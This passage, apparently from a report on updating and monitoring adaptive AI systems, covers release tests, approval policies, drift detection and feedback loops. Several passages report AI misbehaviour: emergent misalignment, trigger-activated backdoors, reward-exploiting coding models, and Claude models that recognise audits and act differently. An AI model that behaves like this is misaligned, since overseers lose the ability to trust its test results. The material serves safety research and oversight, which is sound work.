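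Later work has found part of the mechanism inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that strongly affects the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds that such patterns exist before the narrow training. Suppressing them throughout that training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a copy without the narrow training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the corresponding directions from the weight updates made almost no difference, so a developer who monitors only the weight updates could miss the change.

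Making the training data more varied does not solve the problem if all of it has the same fault. When the researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects, the broad misalignment got worse.

These experiments don't predict what will happen in live systems, where feedback is rarely wrong in every example. But Betley and colleagues cite other work in which models that learned to exploit their rewards also became broadly misaligned. Adaptive systems do learn to exploit rewards, so a coding assistant that learns to cheat on its tests might also get worse at things that coding tests don't cover.

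The wider measures can also miss problems. Betley and colleagues trained another model on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, and saw more misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training data in format. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger, so ordinary questions would not reveal the problem. A developer should ask some questions in the format of the new training data and some in other formats. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards, which can help a developer choose what to ask.

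A developer who finds the problem may be able to fix it with little additional training. The OpenAI researchers reversed the misalignment by training on small amounts of harmless data, even when that data was unrelated to alignment. Their "toxic persona" measure sometimes detected the problem before any misaligned answers appeared. In the later study, however, editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency.

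### Waiting for enough reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an update method that itself requires a minimum amount of evidence. The method is designed for guardrails, the programs that allow or refuse an AI agent's actions. The underlying model stays fixed, but when users report mistakes, another model turns the reports into written rules that the guardrail uses in later decisions. One such rule allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information.

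LiSA keeps a broad rule out of use until enough reports support it. With s supporting reports and c contradicting ones, its confidence in the rule is:

confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how accurate the rule might be, starting from the assumption that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Its 5th percentile is a cautious estimate, which the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. One supporting report gives a confidence of 22%, whereas a simple success rate would already be 100%. Four supporting reports give 54.9% and five give 61%. The default threshold is 55%, so a rule needs five reports if there are no contradictions and about seven if there is one.

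Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated requests about privacy and harmful actions, over five or ten days. They scored the decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to allowing and refusing, and repeated the test with a fifth of the reports reversed at random. They also tested an adapted version of ReasoningBank, an earlier method that uses broad rules without waiting for more evidence.

| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports reversed |
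|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the evidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The threshold made little difference when every report was correct, but it prevented most of the damage from wrong ones. Using the simple success rate as the threshold gave 0.883 with reversed reports, because a single report gives the same rate as many unanimous ones.

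LiSA also writes narrow rules where similar cases have different correct answers. For example, colleagues may share information for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need. These rules don't have to pass the threshold, so one report on each side can be enough to create one, but the guardrail receives the number of reports supporting each rule. Removing the narrow rules lowered the score on correct reports to 0.931, a larger loss than removing the threshold caused.

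The five-report minimum for broad rules is weaker than it looks. LiSA counts reports, not the people who made them, so one user could supply all five. It also treats each day's reports as a single group. If seven of them concern actions that the guardrail should have refused and one concerns an action it should have allowed, a new refusal rule starts with seven supporting reports and one contradiction, which is enough to pass even if only one of the seven was about the rule's subject. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas a coordinated group would make the same false report many times. Anyone who adopts the method could fix much of this by counting only reports on the rule's subject, with at most one from each user.

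## Testing an update before release

An update can stay within every size limit, draw on broad evidence and still make worse decisions than the version it replaces. A release test checks for this after the system has learned a change and before the change affects anyone. The usual procedure is to freeze the updated version, test it on past cases, run it alongside the live version without using its decisions, let it decide a small share of cases, and then either widen its use or roll it back.

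### From a frozen copy to full release

Freezing means saving an exact copy of the candidate (the version under test) and stopping all learning in that copy. If the benefits office let a candidate keep learning during a four-week test, the version it released would have changed 20 times since the test began. For an agent built on a language model, the copy has to include the instructions, memory and tools. If an outside supplier runs the model, the developer also needs a fixed version of it, because the supplier could otherwise replace the model during the test.

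The office then runs the candidate on past claims whose outcomes staff know. Some are held-back cases, which were not used to train the candidate. Others are regression cases, a fixed list that every version must get right, such as a claim that an earlier version scored wrongly because someone had entered monthly income as weekly. Cursor runs a suite of coding regression tests in each five-hour cycle. Regression cases are good at catching known faults that return, but not unforeseen ones. Held-back cases can reveal a new fault if there are enough of them. A year's 2,600 random checks at the benefits office would contain only about 84 errors, so a small difference between two versions could easily be due to chance.

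In a shadow run, the candidate scores each day's real claims, but staff keep working from the live version's list. This catches faults that appear only with current data, such as a field that a new form leaves blank. It also shows how many decisions would change, but not whether the changes are improvements. If the candidate would replace 25 of the week's 500 selected claims, staff learn nothing about the 25 new ones unless they check them as well. A shadow run also can't show how claimants would react, because the candidate's selections don't affect them.

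A high rate of agreement in a shadow run can be misleading. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system of AI agents with an automatic checker that could recommend blocking a task but could not block it. The checker agreed with the system's rules 98.58% of the time, but only two of its 518 recommendations to block a task were correct, so it remained advisory.

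Using the candidate on a small share of cases produces real outcomes. Suppose the office picks 5% of claimants at random, uses the candidate to rank their 500 weekly claims, and has staff check the top 25. If the live version finds errors in 20% of its checks, a candidate half as good would find them in 10%. A longer trial would distinguish the two versions much more reliably than a single week would.

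| Length of trial | Roll back if staff find | Chance of catching a candidate half as good | Chance of rejecting one that is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 25 checks | 2 errors or fewer | 54% | 10% |
| Four weeks, 100 checks | 14 errors or fewer | 93% | 8% |

The office should set the limit before the trial starts. If it checked the results every day and widened the release after the first good one, a poor candidate would have many chances to pass by luck. A group sequential test allows several checks by dividing the permitted chance of a false pass among them.

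Four weeks is a long time for a program that changes every night, so the office could combine a month's learning into one candidate update. This may reduce performance only slightly, since monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining at the hospital in Perth.

A small release will miss some harm. A fault that affects one claim in 2,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a four-week trial, and an appeal that takes 60 days arrives after the trial has ended. Some feedback loops also appear only when an update reaches many users. For example, a navigation app can send 5% of drivers down a side road without jamming it. If the trial measures user approval, a harmful update may pass because people like it, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025.

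If the results are good, the office can extend the candidate to a quarter of claims and then to all of them. If they are bad, it restores the previous version, which takes minutes if someone has kept a working copy. But a rollback doesn't recall letters or correct wrong decisions, so the office also needs a list of the claims the bad version handled. It should keep the outcomes from those claims out of training until staff have examined them, or the restored version may learn the same fault. If Monday's update caused the problem and staff notice on Friday, restoring the version from before Monday also discards the good updates made since.

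The office should rehearse all this, because a rollback procedure that nobody has used may not work. Nguyen and Tran's system had one, but no real rollback had taken place, so they make no claim about how well it works.

### How small losses add up

A system can get steadily worse even though every update passes its test. Release tests often check whether a candidate is "not much worse" than an earlier version, since requiring improvement on every measure would block many useful changes. A candidate that loses a little on one measure and gains on another can pass, and small losses like this can add up over successive updates.

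The FDA's discussion paper proposed that companies could agree on their procedure for changes in advance and then release updates without further permission, but it did not say how the procedure should decide which updates to approve. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They judged diagnostic models by sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable relative to an earlier version if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

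Suppose each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next. Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, because its loss is only half the 0.05 margin and the other measure improves. But every pair of updates lowers each measure by 0.0125.

| Updates approved | Change in sensitivity since the first version | Change in specificity since the first version |
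|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Each new drug in a series can prove not much worse than the last while the standard of treatment falls. A perfectly accurate comparison with the first version of the algorithm would stop the decline at the second update, because by then neither measure would be better than at the start.

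Feng and colleagues compared five ways of approving updates, and also a model that never changed:

- **Approve everything.** No test takes place.
- **Test against the last version.** The candidate must be acceptable compared with the most recently approved version, with a 5% chance of a false pass.
- **Test against the first version.** The test is the same, but the comparison is always with the original.
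- **Limit the number of bad approvals.** The candidate must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 in any window of 15 updates.
- **Limit the ratio of bad approvals.** The tests for approval are the same, but the policy can take more risks after it has found clear improvements.

Each candidate's tests use up part of the 0.2 limit on the number of bad approvals, and that part becomes available again when the tests leave the window. If the limit is divided evenly, each candidate is allowed a false-pass chance of about 0.013, roughly a quarter of what the simpler tests allow, so it needs stronger evidence to pass. With an infinite window, the used parts would never become available again, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

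The last policy also sets its limit at 0.2, but applies it to this ratio:

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has proved no worse than the previous benchmark on either measure and better on at least one. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, because a company could inflate that number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

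The researchers ran each scenario 50 times. The table shows sensitivity, and specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Slow decline, final version | Rise and fall, final version | Retraining on more data, average over time | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
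| Test against the last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Test against the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

In the slow decline, each candidate lost and gained by the amounts in the earlier example. Testing against the last version let through about nine updates in 200 rounds, and both measures fell by about 0.07. Testing against the first version nearly stopped the decline but did badly in the second scenario, where candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The first version was so weak that a candidate could beat it even when much worse than the current version. This policy approved 43 versions, with as many as 6.3 bad approvals in a window on average. The two policies with error limits made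 no bad approvals.

Those policies also refused many good updates. In the third scenario, the developer kept retraining the model on more data, and most new versions were improvements. Approving everything put 39 versions into use, counting the first, while the limit on the number of bad approvals allowed only about three. All the policies that allowed changes reached a sensitivity of at least 0.95 by the end, so the refusals delayed the improvement but didn't prevent it. Average sensitivity was 0.825 under the limit, compared with 0.922 when everything was approved, a difference of about ten more missed cases per 100 sick patients.

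Feng and colleagues consider the loss of good updates modest. That is fair compared with the simpler tests, which averaged 0.840 and 0.845, but much less so compared with approving everything. Approving everything looks good in a scenario where the developer rarely makes a mistake, but it was disastrous in the slow decline.

Even the strictest policy permits occasional errors. At the benefits office, a window of 15 updates lasts three weeks, so a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window would allow about three a year on average. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic policies can't control errors indefinitely without refusing too many good updates. They suggest that experts do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For the office's nightly program, that would mean about 520 updates between reviews.

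### When conditions change

Both error limits assume that a version that is better than another now will still be better later. Feng and colleagues also simulated candidates that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The policy that limited the number of bad approvals accepted some of these candidates, and average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for the model that never changed.

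In a follow-up, Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method that learns which approval policy to use. Several policies run side by side. One approves almost everything, another requires a statistical test, and another refuses all predictions and refers every case to a person. After each round, the method adjusts the weight of each policy according to its recent loss:

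new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

The weights always add up to 1, and λ sets how quickly they change. In Feng's simulations, λ averaged 1.6. If two policies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 each round, the better one has 58% of the weight after one round and 83% after five. The system combines the policies' choices in proportion to their weights, so it can partially approve a new version instead of fully accepting or rejecting it.

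Because referring a case to a person counts as a fixed loss, the method keeps the average loss below that amount plus a chosen margin, provided conditions change by no more than an assumed amount at each step. This limit can still be high. Feng set the loss for a referral equal to the first version's loss and the margin to 60% of that amount, so the guarantee allowed an average loss up to 60% higher than the first version's.

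The method performed better than its guarantee. With 12 policies to choose from, it matched or beat the best of four fixed policies in all four simulations, although the best fixed policy varied between simulations. Feng also tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. With quarterly retraining, approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for the new method. On a decade of Yelp reviews, where the model predicted each reviewer's star rating, repeated statistical tests did best and the new method was almost as good. Coming close to the best policy in both cases is useful because nobody knows in advance which policy will do best.

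The method would be harder to use at the benefits office. It requires correct outcomes for a representative sample in every round, and the office would get those only from its random checks. It also tracks only one measure. Every referral would take up some of the 500 checks that staff have time for, so each one would be a greater burden as staff became busier.

### Using the same test cases again

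Good test cases are expensive, so a developer may test every candidate update on the same ones. If a candidate fails and a slightly altered version passes, the alteration may have improved the system, or it may only suit those cases. A developer who keeps building on whatever passes will gradually fit the system to the test, even without looking at the cases, because each result reveals something about them.

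*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The model was already the best possible, so any change would make it worse. The developer altered weights on irrelevant features and went further in the same direction whenever a change passed. With a 10% chance of a false pass on each test, the developer got at least one harmful change approved in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the model's ranking measure had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

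One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each candidate update passed, and to make the test stricter. Each candidate can depend on all the earlier results, so 15 tests involve 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible candidates. Dividing a total false-pass chance of 10% equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. A test this strict keeps the total false-pass chance within 10% but rejects many good updates.

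The study describes three alternatives to dividing the permitted error equally among tests. The first lets later tests reuse a candidate's share of the permitted error if that candidate passes. The second also accounts for the tendency of similar successive versions to pass or fail together. In the third, the developer describes the planned updates in advance, and the test is less strict for candidates that stay close to the plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 tests, equal division led to an average of two approved updates, compared with 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the three methods. All of them kept the chance of approving any harmful change within 10%.

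Testing each candidate on new data avoids the problem. The 2019 study used only data collected after the developer had proposed the candidate. The benefits office could do the same with its random checks, using each batch first to test the current candidate and then as training data.

### Testing one named change at a time

The office's nightly update changes many weights together, so if a test fails, nobody can easily tell which change was responsible. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, proposes a stricter design for AI agents that process credit applications. The underlying language model's weights stay fixed, and only the "harness" around it may change, meaning its instructions, tool use and checks. Each candidate update makes one change that a reviewer can name, such as raising a threshold or replacing one check with another. The disadvantage is that the system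 can learn only what a change to the harness can express.

Akhtyamov tested this in a simulation of 23,000 alerts about the owners of companies that had applied. The program flagged an alert if it was of a relevant type and the owner held at least 25% of the company. After 70% of the alerts, the rule changed in one of three ways: the threshold rose, some types of alert stopped counting, or the program had to work out ownership through a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 40% of the applicant has an effective stake of 24%. After each change, the old program flagged too many cases.

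Staff reviewed every flagged case but audited only 5% of the cleared ones, so the program's false alarms were visible and most of its misses were not. A search program proposed changes in response to the visible errors, and a gate tested each candidate on past cases. To pass, a candidate had to meet two conditions:

- It had to reduce the type of error it was meant to fix, with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval above zero.
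- It could give wrong answers in no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version got right.

For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any candidate with fewer visible errors in the latest batch. Another version kept the gate but used the old rule to decide which answers were correct. Each version ran 90 times.

| | Gate with the new rule | Visible errors only | Gate with the old rule |
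|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 | 8,490 |
| Candidates admitted | 144 | 550 | 0 |
| Harmful candidates admitted | 0 | 309 | 0 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of true flags missed | 0 | 49 | 0 |

The simpler check failed because it counted all the false alarms but few of the misses. A change that removed 100 false alarms but caused 1,000 misses would remove 100 counted errors and add only about 50. In one scenario, the program missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false-alarm rate matched the correct program's. The benefits office would run the same risk if it judged updates only by the share of its checks that found no error.

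One rejected candidate shows why the gate needs both conditions. It stopped treating formal designations as a reason to flag an owner. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added four, a net reduction of 6.2 percentage points, so the candidate easily met the first condition. But it failed the second because it gave wrong answers in 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current version got right, or 12.9%. A replacement check that followed the whole chain of ownership later passed the gate. It reduced false alarms by 26.3 percentage points and turned only 0.31% of correct answers into wrong ones.

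Testing against the old rule blocked every candidate, including the exactly correct program, which came up 470 times, because the old rule counts a correct adaptation as an error. So when benefit rules change, the office has to update the answers to its regression cases before it tests anything. In Akhtyamov's design, people write the new rule as a program and apply it to the stored cases. If they write it wrongly, the gate will favour candidates that repeat the mistake.

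The gate sometimes rejected good changes even when it had the right answers. Akhtyamov had added random errors to 2% of cases, and in the hardest scenario these errors pushed the correct replacement over the 0.5% limit, so the program recovered in only five of ten runs. Raising the limit to 1% let it recover in all ten without admitting a harmful change.

These results are good evidence that judging updates by visible errors is dangerous, but weaker evidence that the gate is safe. The data were synthetic, and neither the agent nor the program that proposed changes was a language model. The correct replacement was already in the library of available checks. Akhtyamov also notes that finding zero harmful changes is weak evidence, because the cases used to look for harm came from the same stream as the cases the gate used. A language model that wrote its own instructions could propose changes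 far outside the range tested.

### Models that recognise tests

A scoring formula gives the same result in a test as in real use, but an advanced language model may recognise the test and behave differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude models during automated audits. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, this activity suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

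Real cases are useful for testing an update because they contain fewer signs of a test. But a model can do real damage even in a small release, so developers often use another AI model as a monitor, which reads the first model's actions and written reasoning and can stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

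## Monitoring a system that keeps changing

A version that passes its release test can still fail later, because claimants, forms and staff habits change and the benefits office's program makes about 65 updates a quarter. Between reviews, the office needs regular measurements that reveal a fault soon enough to act on it.

### What to watch

| What to watch | Example at the benefits office | When the office knows | What it leaves open |
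|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of claims with no income recorded | Same day | Whether decisions have got worse |
| Decisions | Number of checks in each district | Same day | Whether the new choices are better |
| Outcomes | Errors found in random checks | Weeks | What caused a change |
| Subgroup results | Errors found among self-employed claimants | Months | Whether chance explains a small group's result |
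| Distance from the reference version | How many of the 500 selected claims both versions would choose | Same day | Which version is right |

Changes in inputs can be detected quickly because every claim has inputs. If a system receives 2,000 claims a day and the share with no income recorded rises from 2% to 6%, the daily count rises from about 40 to about 120. An increase that large would almost never happen by chance.

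*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four medical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organization began using them. Nobody changed the models, but all four got worse. Missing inputs and late data became more common before or alongside the decline, but for one system the outcomes needed to measure the decline took up to eight weeks to arrive.

Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs, was usually the first thing to fail. One measure of it, the calibration slope, should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. For the system that predicted which patients would deteriorate, the slope fell from 1.01 before release to 0.88 in the first six months, while the usual ranking measure barely moved, from 0.82 to 0.81. The imaging system's ranking measure fell more, from 0.86 to 0.79 over the whole period,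 so it makes sense to monitor both calibration and ranking. These associations come from four systems in one organization and don't prove that missing data caused the decline.

A change in inputs may also do little harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses to predict hospital admissions. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. The shift justified a correction but was hardly an emergency. A simulation found that, if left uncorrected for 18 months, it would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

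A model's average performance can hide a larger decline for some groups of patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicted deaths in hospital. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a particular blood test, the ranking measure fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

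### Frozen copies and comparison groups

A locked model can get worse only because of changes outside it, but an adaptive system can also get worse because of its own updates. To distinguish these causes, the office can permanently run a frozen copy of the reference version in shadow mode. It can then use the checked claims, weighted to account for their chances of selection, to estimate how many errors each version would miss.

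| Live version | Frozen reference version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Updates have damaged the system |
| Worse | Worse | The world or an input has changed, and updates have not kept up |
| Unchanged | Worse | The world has changed, and updates have kept up |

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, applied their monitoring method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm for a locked version, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

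Comparing the live version with a frozen copy can't show how the live version changes people's behaviour, because both versions score the same people. Suppose the live version starts sending longer forms to more claimants, and the overall error rate rises from 4% to 5%. Both versions may look worse, as if something outside the system had changed. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that monitoring such a system is a question about cause and effect, and that this question determines whether ordinary records are enough or the office needs an experiment.

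The office could set up a comparison group by picking 5% of claimants at random and using the reference version to choose which forms they receive. If errors rise among everyone else but not in this group, the live version is probably the cause. But reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5% would take about 6,700 random checks in each group, so an office that does 50 random checks a week could detect only much larger effects.

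### The cumulative-sum chart

The office also has to decide when a few bad weeks are more than bad luck. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small signs of trouble:

S = max(0, previous S + observation − allowance)

The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. At the benefits office, the observation is the number of missed errors found in the week's 50 random checks. About 3.2% of the claims outside the top 450 contain errors, so the checks find 1.6 a week on average, or 3.2 if the miss rate doubles. The allowance should lie between these two averages, and 2 keeps the arithmetic simple. In normal times S keeps falling back to zero but can't go below it, so a long run of good weeks can't offset a later decline. If the miss rate doubles, S rises by about 1.2 a week.

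With a threshold of 6, the chart might look like this if the miss rate doubled at the start of week 4:

| Week | Errors found | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 2, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 + 3 − 2 | 6: alarm |

No single week here would prove much, not even week 6, since about one normal week in 44 produces five or more errors.

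A lower threshold detects a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes a common way to choose the settings so that the average time before an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The table gives both averages for the office, starting from S = 0. With more than 50 random checks a week, the office updates the chart after every 50.

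| Random checks a week | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 36 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 50 | 6 | 105 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
| 50 | 8 | 272 weeks | 6.9 weeks |
| 100 | 8 | 136 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 200 | 9 | 107 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

With 50 random checks and a threshold of 6, the program makes about 26 more updates and misses about 1,600 more errors than usual before the alarm. Raising the random checks to 200 cuts the delay before the alarm by almost two-thirds, with about the same rate of false alarms. But it leaves 150 fewer checks for high-scoring claims, so the office would find up to about 25 fewer errors a week.

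The office could instead count errors once a quarter. In 13 weeks, 650 random checks would find about 21 missed errors, or about 42 if the miss rate had doubled. An alarm at 31 would catch a doubling that lasted the whole quarter about 97% of the time, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm. But the office would have to wait until the end of the quarter for the result. If the doubling began halfway through, the count would reach only about 32, and the alarm would catch it only slightly more than half the time.

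Changes in small groups take much longer to detect. A group that makes a tenth of the claims gets about five of the 50 random checks a week, so a chart for that group with a threshold of 6 would need about a year to detect a doubling. Running many charts also multiplies false alarms, just as testing many subgroups does. If 20 unrelated charts each gave a false alarm every 105 weeks, staff would see one about every five weeks and might start to ignore them.

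The same kind of chart can monitor decisions, which are available immediately. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated monitoring two chest X-ray programs with images from two groups of British hospitals. For each type of finding, they used a chart to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the program would report it, given the patient's age and sex. They simulated 5,000 stable histories per finding and chose thresholds that gave about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Such a chart can show that a program has begun to report more pneumonia, but not whether more patients have it.

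*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents a different kind of detector, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), for data that change at an unknown pace. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations, splits it at different points and compares the averages on either side. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance.

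ADWIN drops older data when it detects a change, which is useful for deciding which data to learn from but makes it a poor guard against lasting harm. Once the older data is gone, a doubled miss rate becomes the baseline and causes no further alarms. The office should base its CUSUM allowance on the reference version's results and keep it fixed until the next review. If it recalculated the allowance from recent weeks, a slow decline could pass unnoticed.

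### When accuracy measures mislead

All these methods need outcomes that the system has not distorted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated what happens when the system distorts them, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients, of whom about 10% died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor trusts it and gives palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient dies. The hospital's records then make the prediction look correct, and the next update trains the model on them.

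Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model predicts death for 70 of them and for 180 of the other 900, so only 28% of its 250 warnings are right. If doctors withhold full treatment from all 250 patients and they all die, every warning will appear correct in the records.

Adam and colleagues avoided this distortion in their tests by setting aside patients whose outcomes the model could not affect. The false-alarm rate among these patients started at about 20% and kept rising over 50 updates, but the area under the curve (AUC) stayed stable. AUC, the ranking measure in the earlier examples, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. If all the scores rise together, their order and the AUC stay the same, but more patients cross the threshold at which doctors withhold treatment.

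Updates that used only the newest data did worst, while including the original training data slowed the damage. In one comparison, a model that was never updated did better than one that kept learning from distorted outcomes, but the updated model did much better when the outcomes were clean. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. The false-alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model less often.

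One proposed warning sign is a jump, after release, in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted. In a test with a model trained on only 100 patients, 30 new patients were enough to detect the jump, but by then the false-alarm rate had risen from 20% to 46%. A real improvement in the model would also raise this share, so the office would still have to find out what caused the jump.

Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, and comparing outcomes among those with the same predicted risk. This works if treatment decisions depend only on recorded factors, or if any bias in who gets treated stays constant. But if doctors trust the model so much that they treat almost everyone it flags, few high-risk patients are left to monitor, and a decline in the model's performance takes longer to detect. Feng and colleagues also say the data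 used to monitor the model must be separate from the data used to update it. At the benefits office, this means keeping the results of some random checks out of the training data.

Staff who carry out random checks also shouldn't see the program's score. In the chest X-ray study, staff at one of the two hospital groups became more likely to accept the AI's findings over three months. Luis and colleagues suspect that staff were increasingly over-relying on the AI. If the same happened at the benefits office, staff would begin to repeat the program's mistakes in the random checks.

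Overall accuracy can be misleading even without feedback. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a fixed formula that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which of its more than five million primary-care patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, overall accuracy stayed at 89.9%, but the share of flagged patients who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288. Overall accuracy did not reflect this because about 88% of all patients were correctly left unflagged in both years.

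In both years, the formula flagged about 48% of the patients who died or entered hospital, so it had hardly become worse at ranking patients. The main change was that these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, while the formula still flagged roughly the top tenth. The benefits office would see a similar fall in its success rate if claimants made fewer errors, because it always checks 500 claims. It should therefore compare that rate with the results of random checks before concluding that the program has become worse.

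### Responding to an alarm

The office should decide in advance what each alarm will trigger and who can order a stop.

| Response | What ends | What continues | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause learning | New updates | Decisions by the current version | New outcomes are unreliable, but the current version is sound |
| Roll back | Decisions by the current version | Decisions by an earlier version | Updates caused the fault, and the earlier version still works |
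| Stop the system | All the system's decisions | Work by staff under a simpler procedure | No version is safe, or the possible harm is too serious to wait |

Pausing updates is quick and easy to reverse, so it can be an automatic first step. During a postal strike, for example, a pause would stop a week of misleading outcomes from changing the weights.

But pausing updates does not make a running system safe. If faulty updates have doubled the miss rate, the paused program keeps the faulty weights and misses about 310 extra errors every week. If a new form has broken an input, the paused program keeps misreading that input. The four systems that Kopanitsa studied learned nothing after release, and all of them got worse. If an agent is built on a language model, its memory may still change after training of its weights stops.

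Pausing updates can do harm if they were keeping the algorithm accurate as conditions changed. When the frozen reference version has got worse but the live version has not, the office should usually let the live version keep learning. In the Toronto simulation, updates triggered by a detected data shift significantly improved predictions during the pandemic.

A rollback makes sense if the frozen copy of the earlier version does better on current claims than the live one. If both versions have got worse, a rollback may achieve nothing, and staff should first look for a broken input or a change in the claims.

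Whether to stop a faulty system depends on what would replace it. If staff picked 500 claims at random, they would find about 20 errors a week, compared with the 100 the program usually finds. A faulty program that still finds 60 may be worth running while staff repair it, if its mistakes only waste checks. If it could also wrongly suspend someone's payments, the office should stop those decisions at the first credible sign of a fault, even though some alarms will be false. Adam and colleagues likewise advise suspending a model caught in a feedback loop until engineers can change how its predictions affect later outcomes.

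## Recording changes and meeting legal duties

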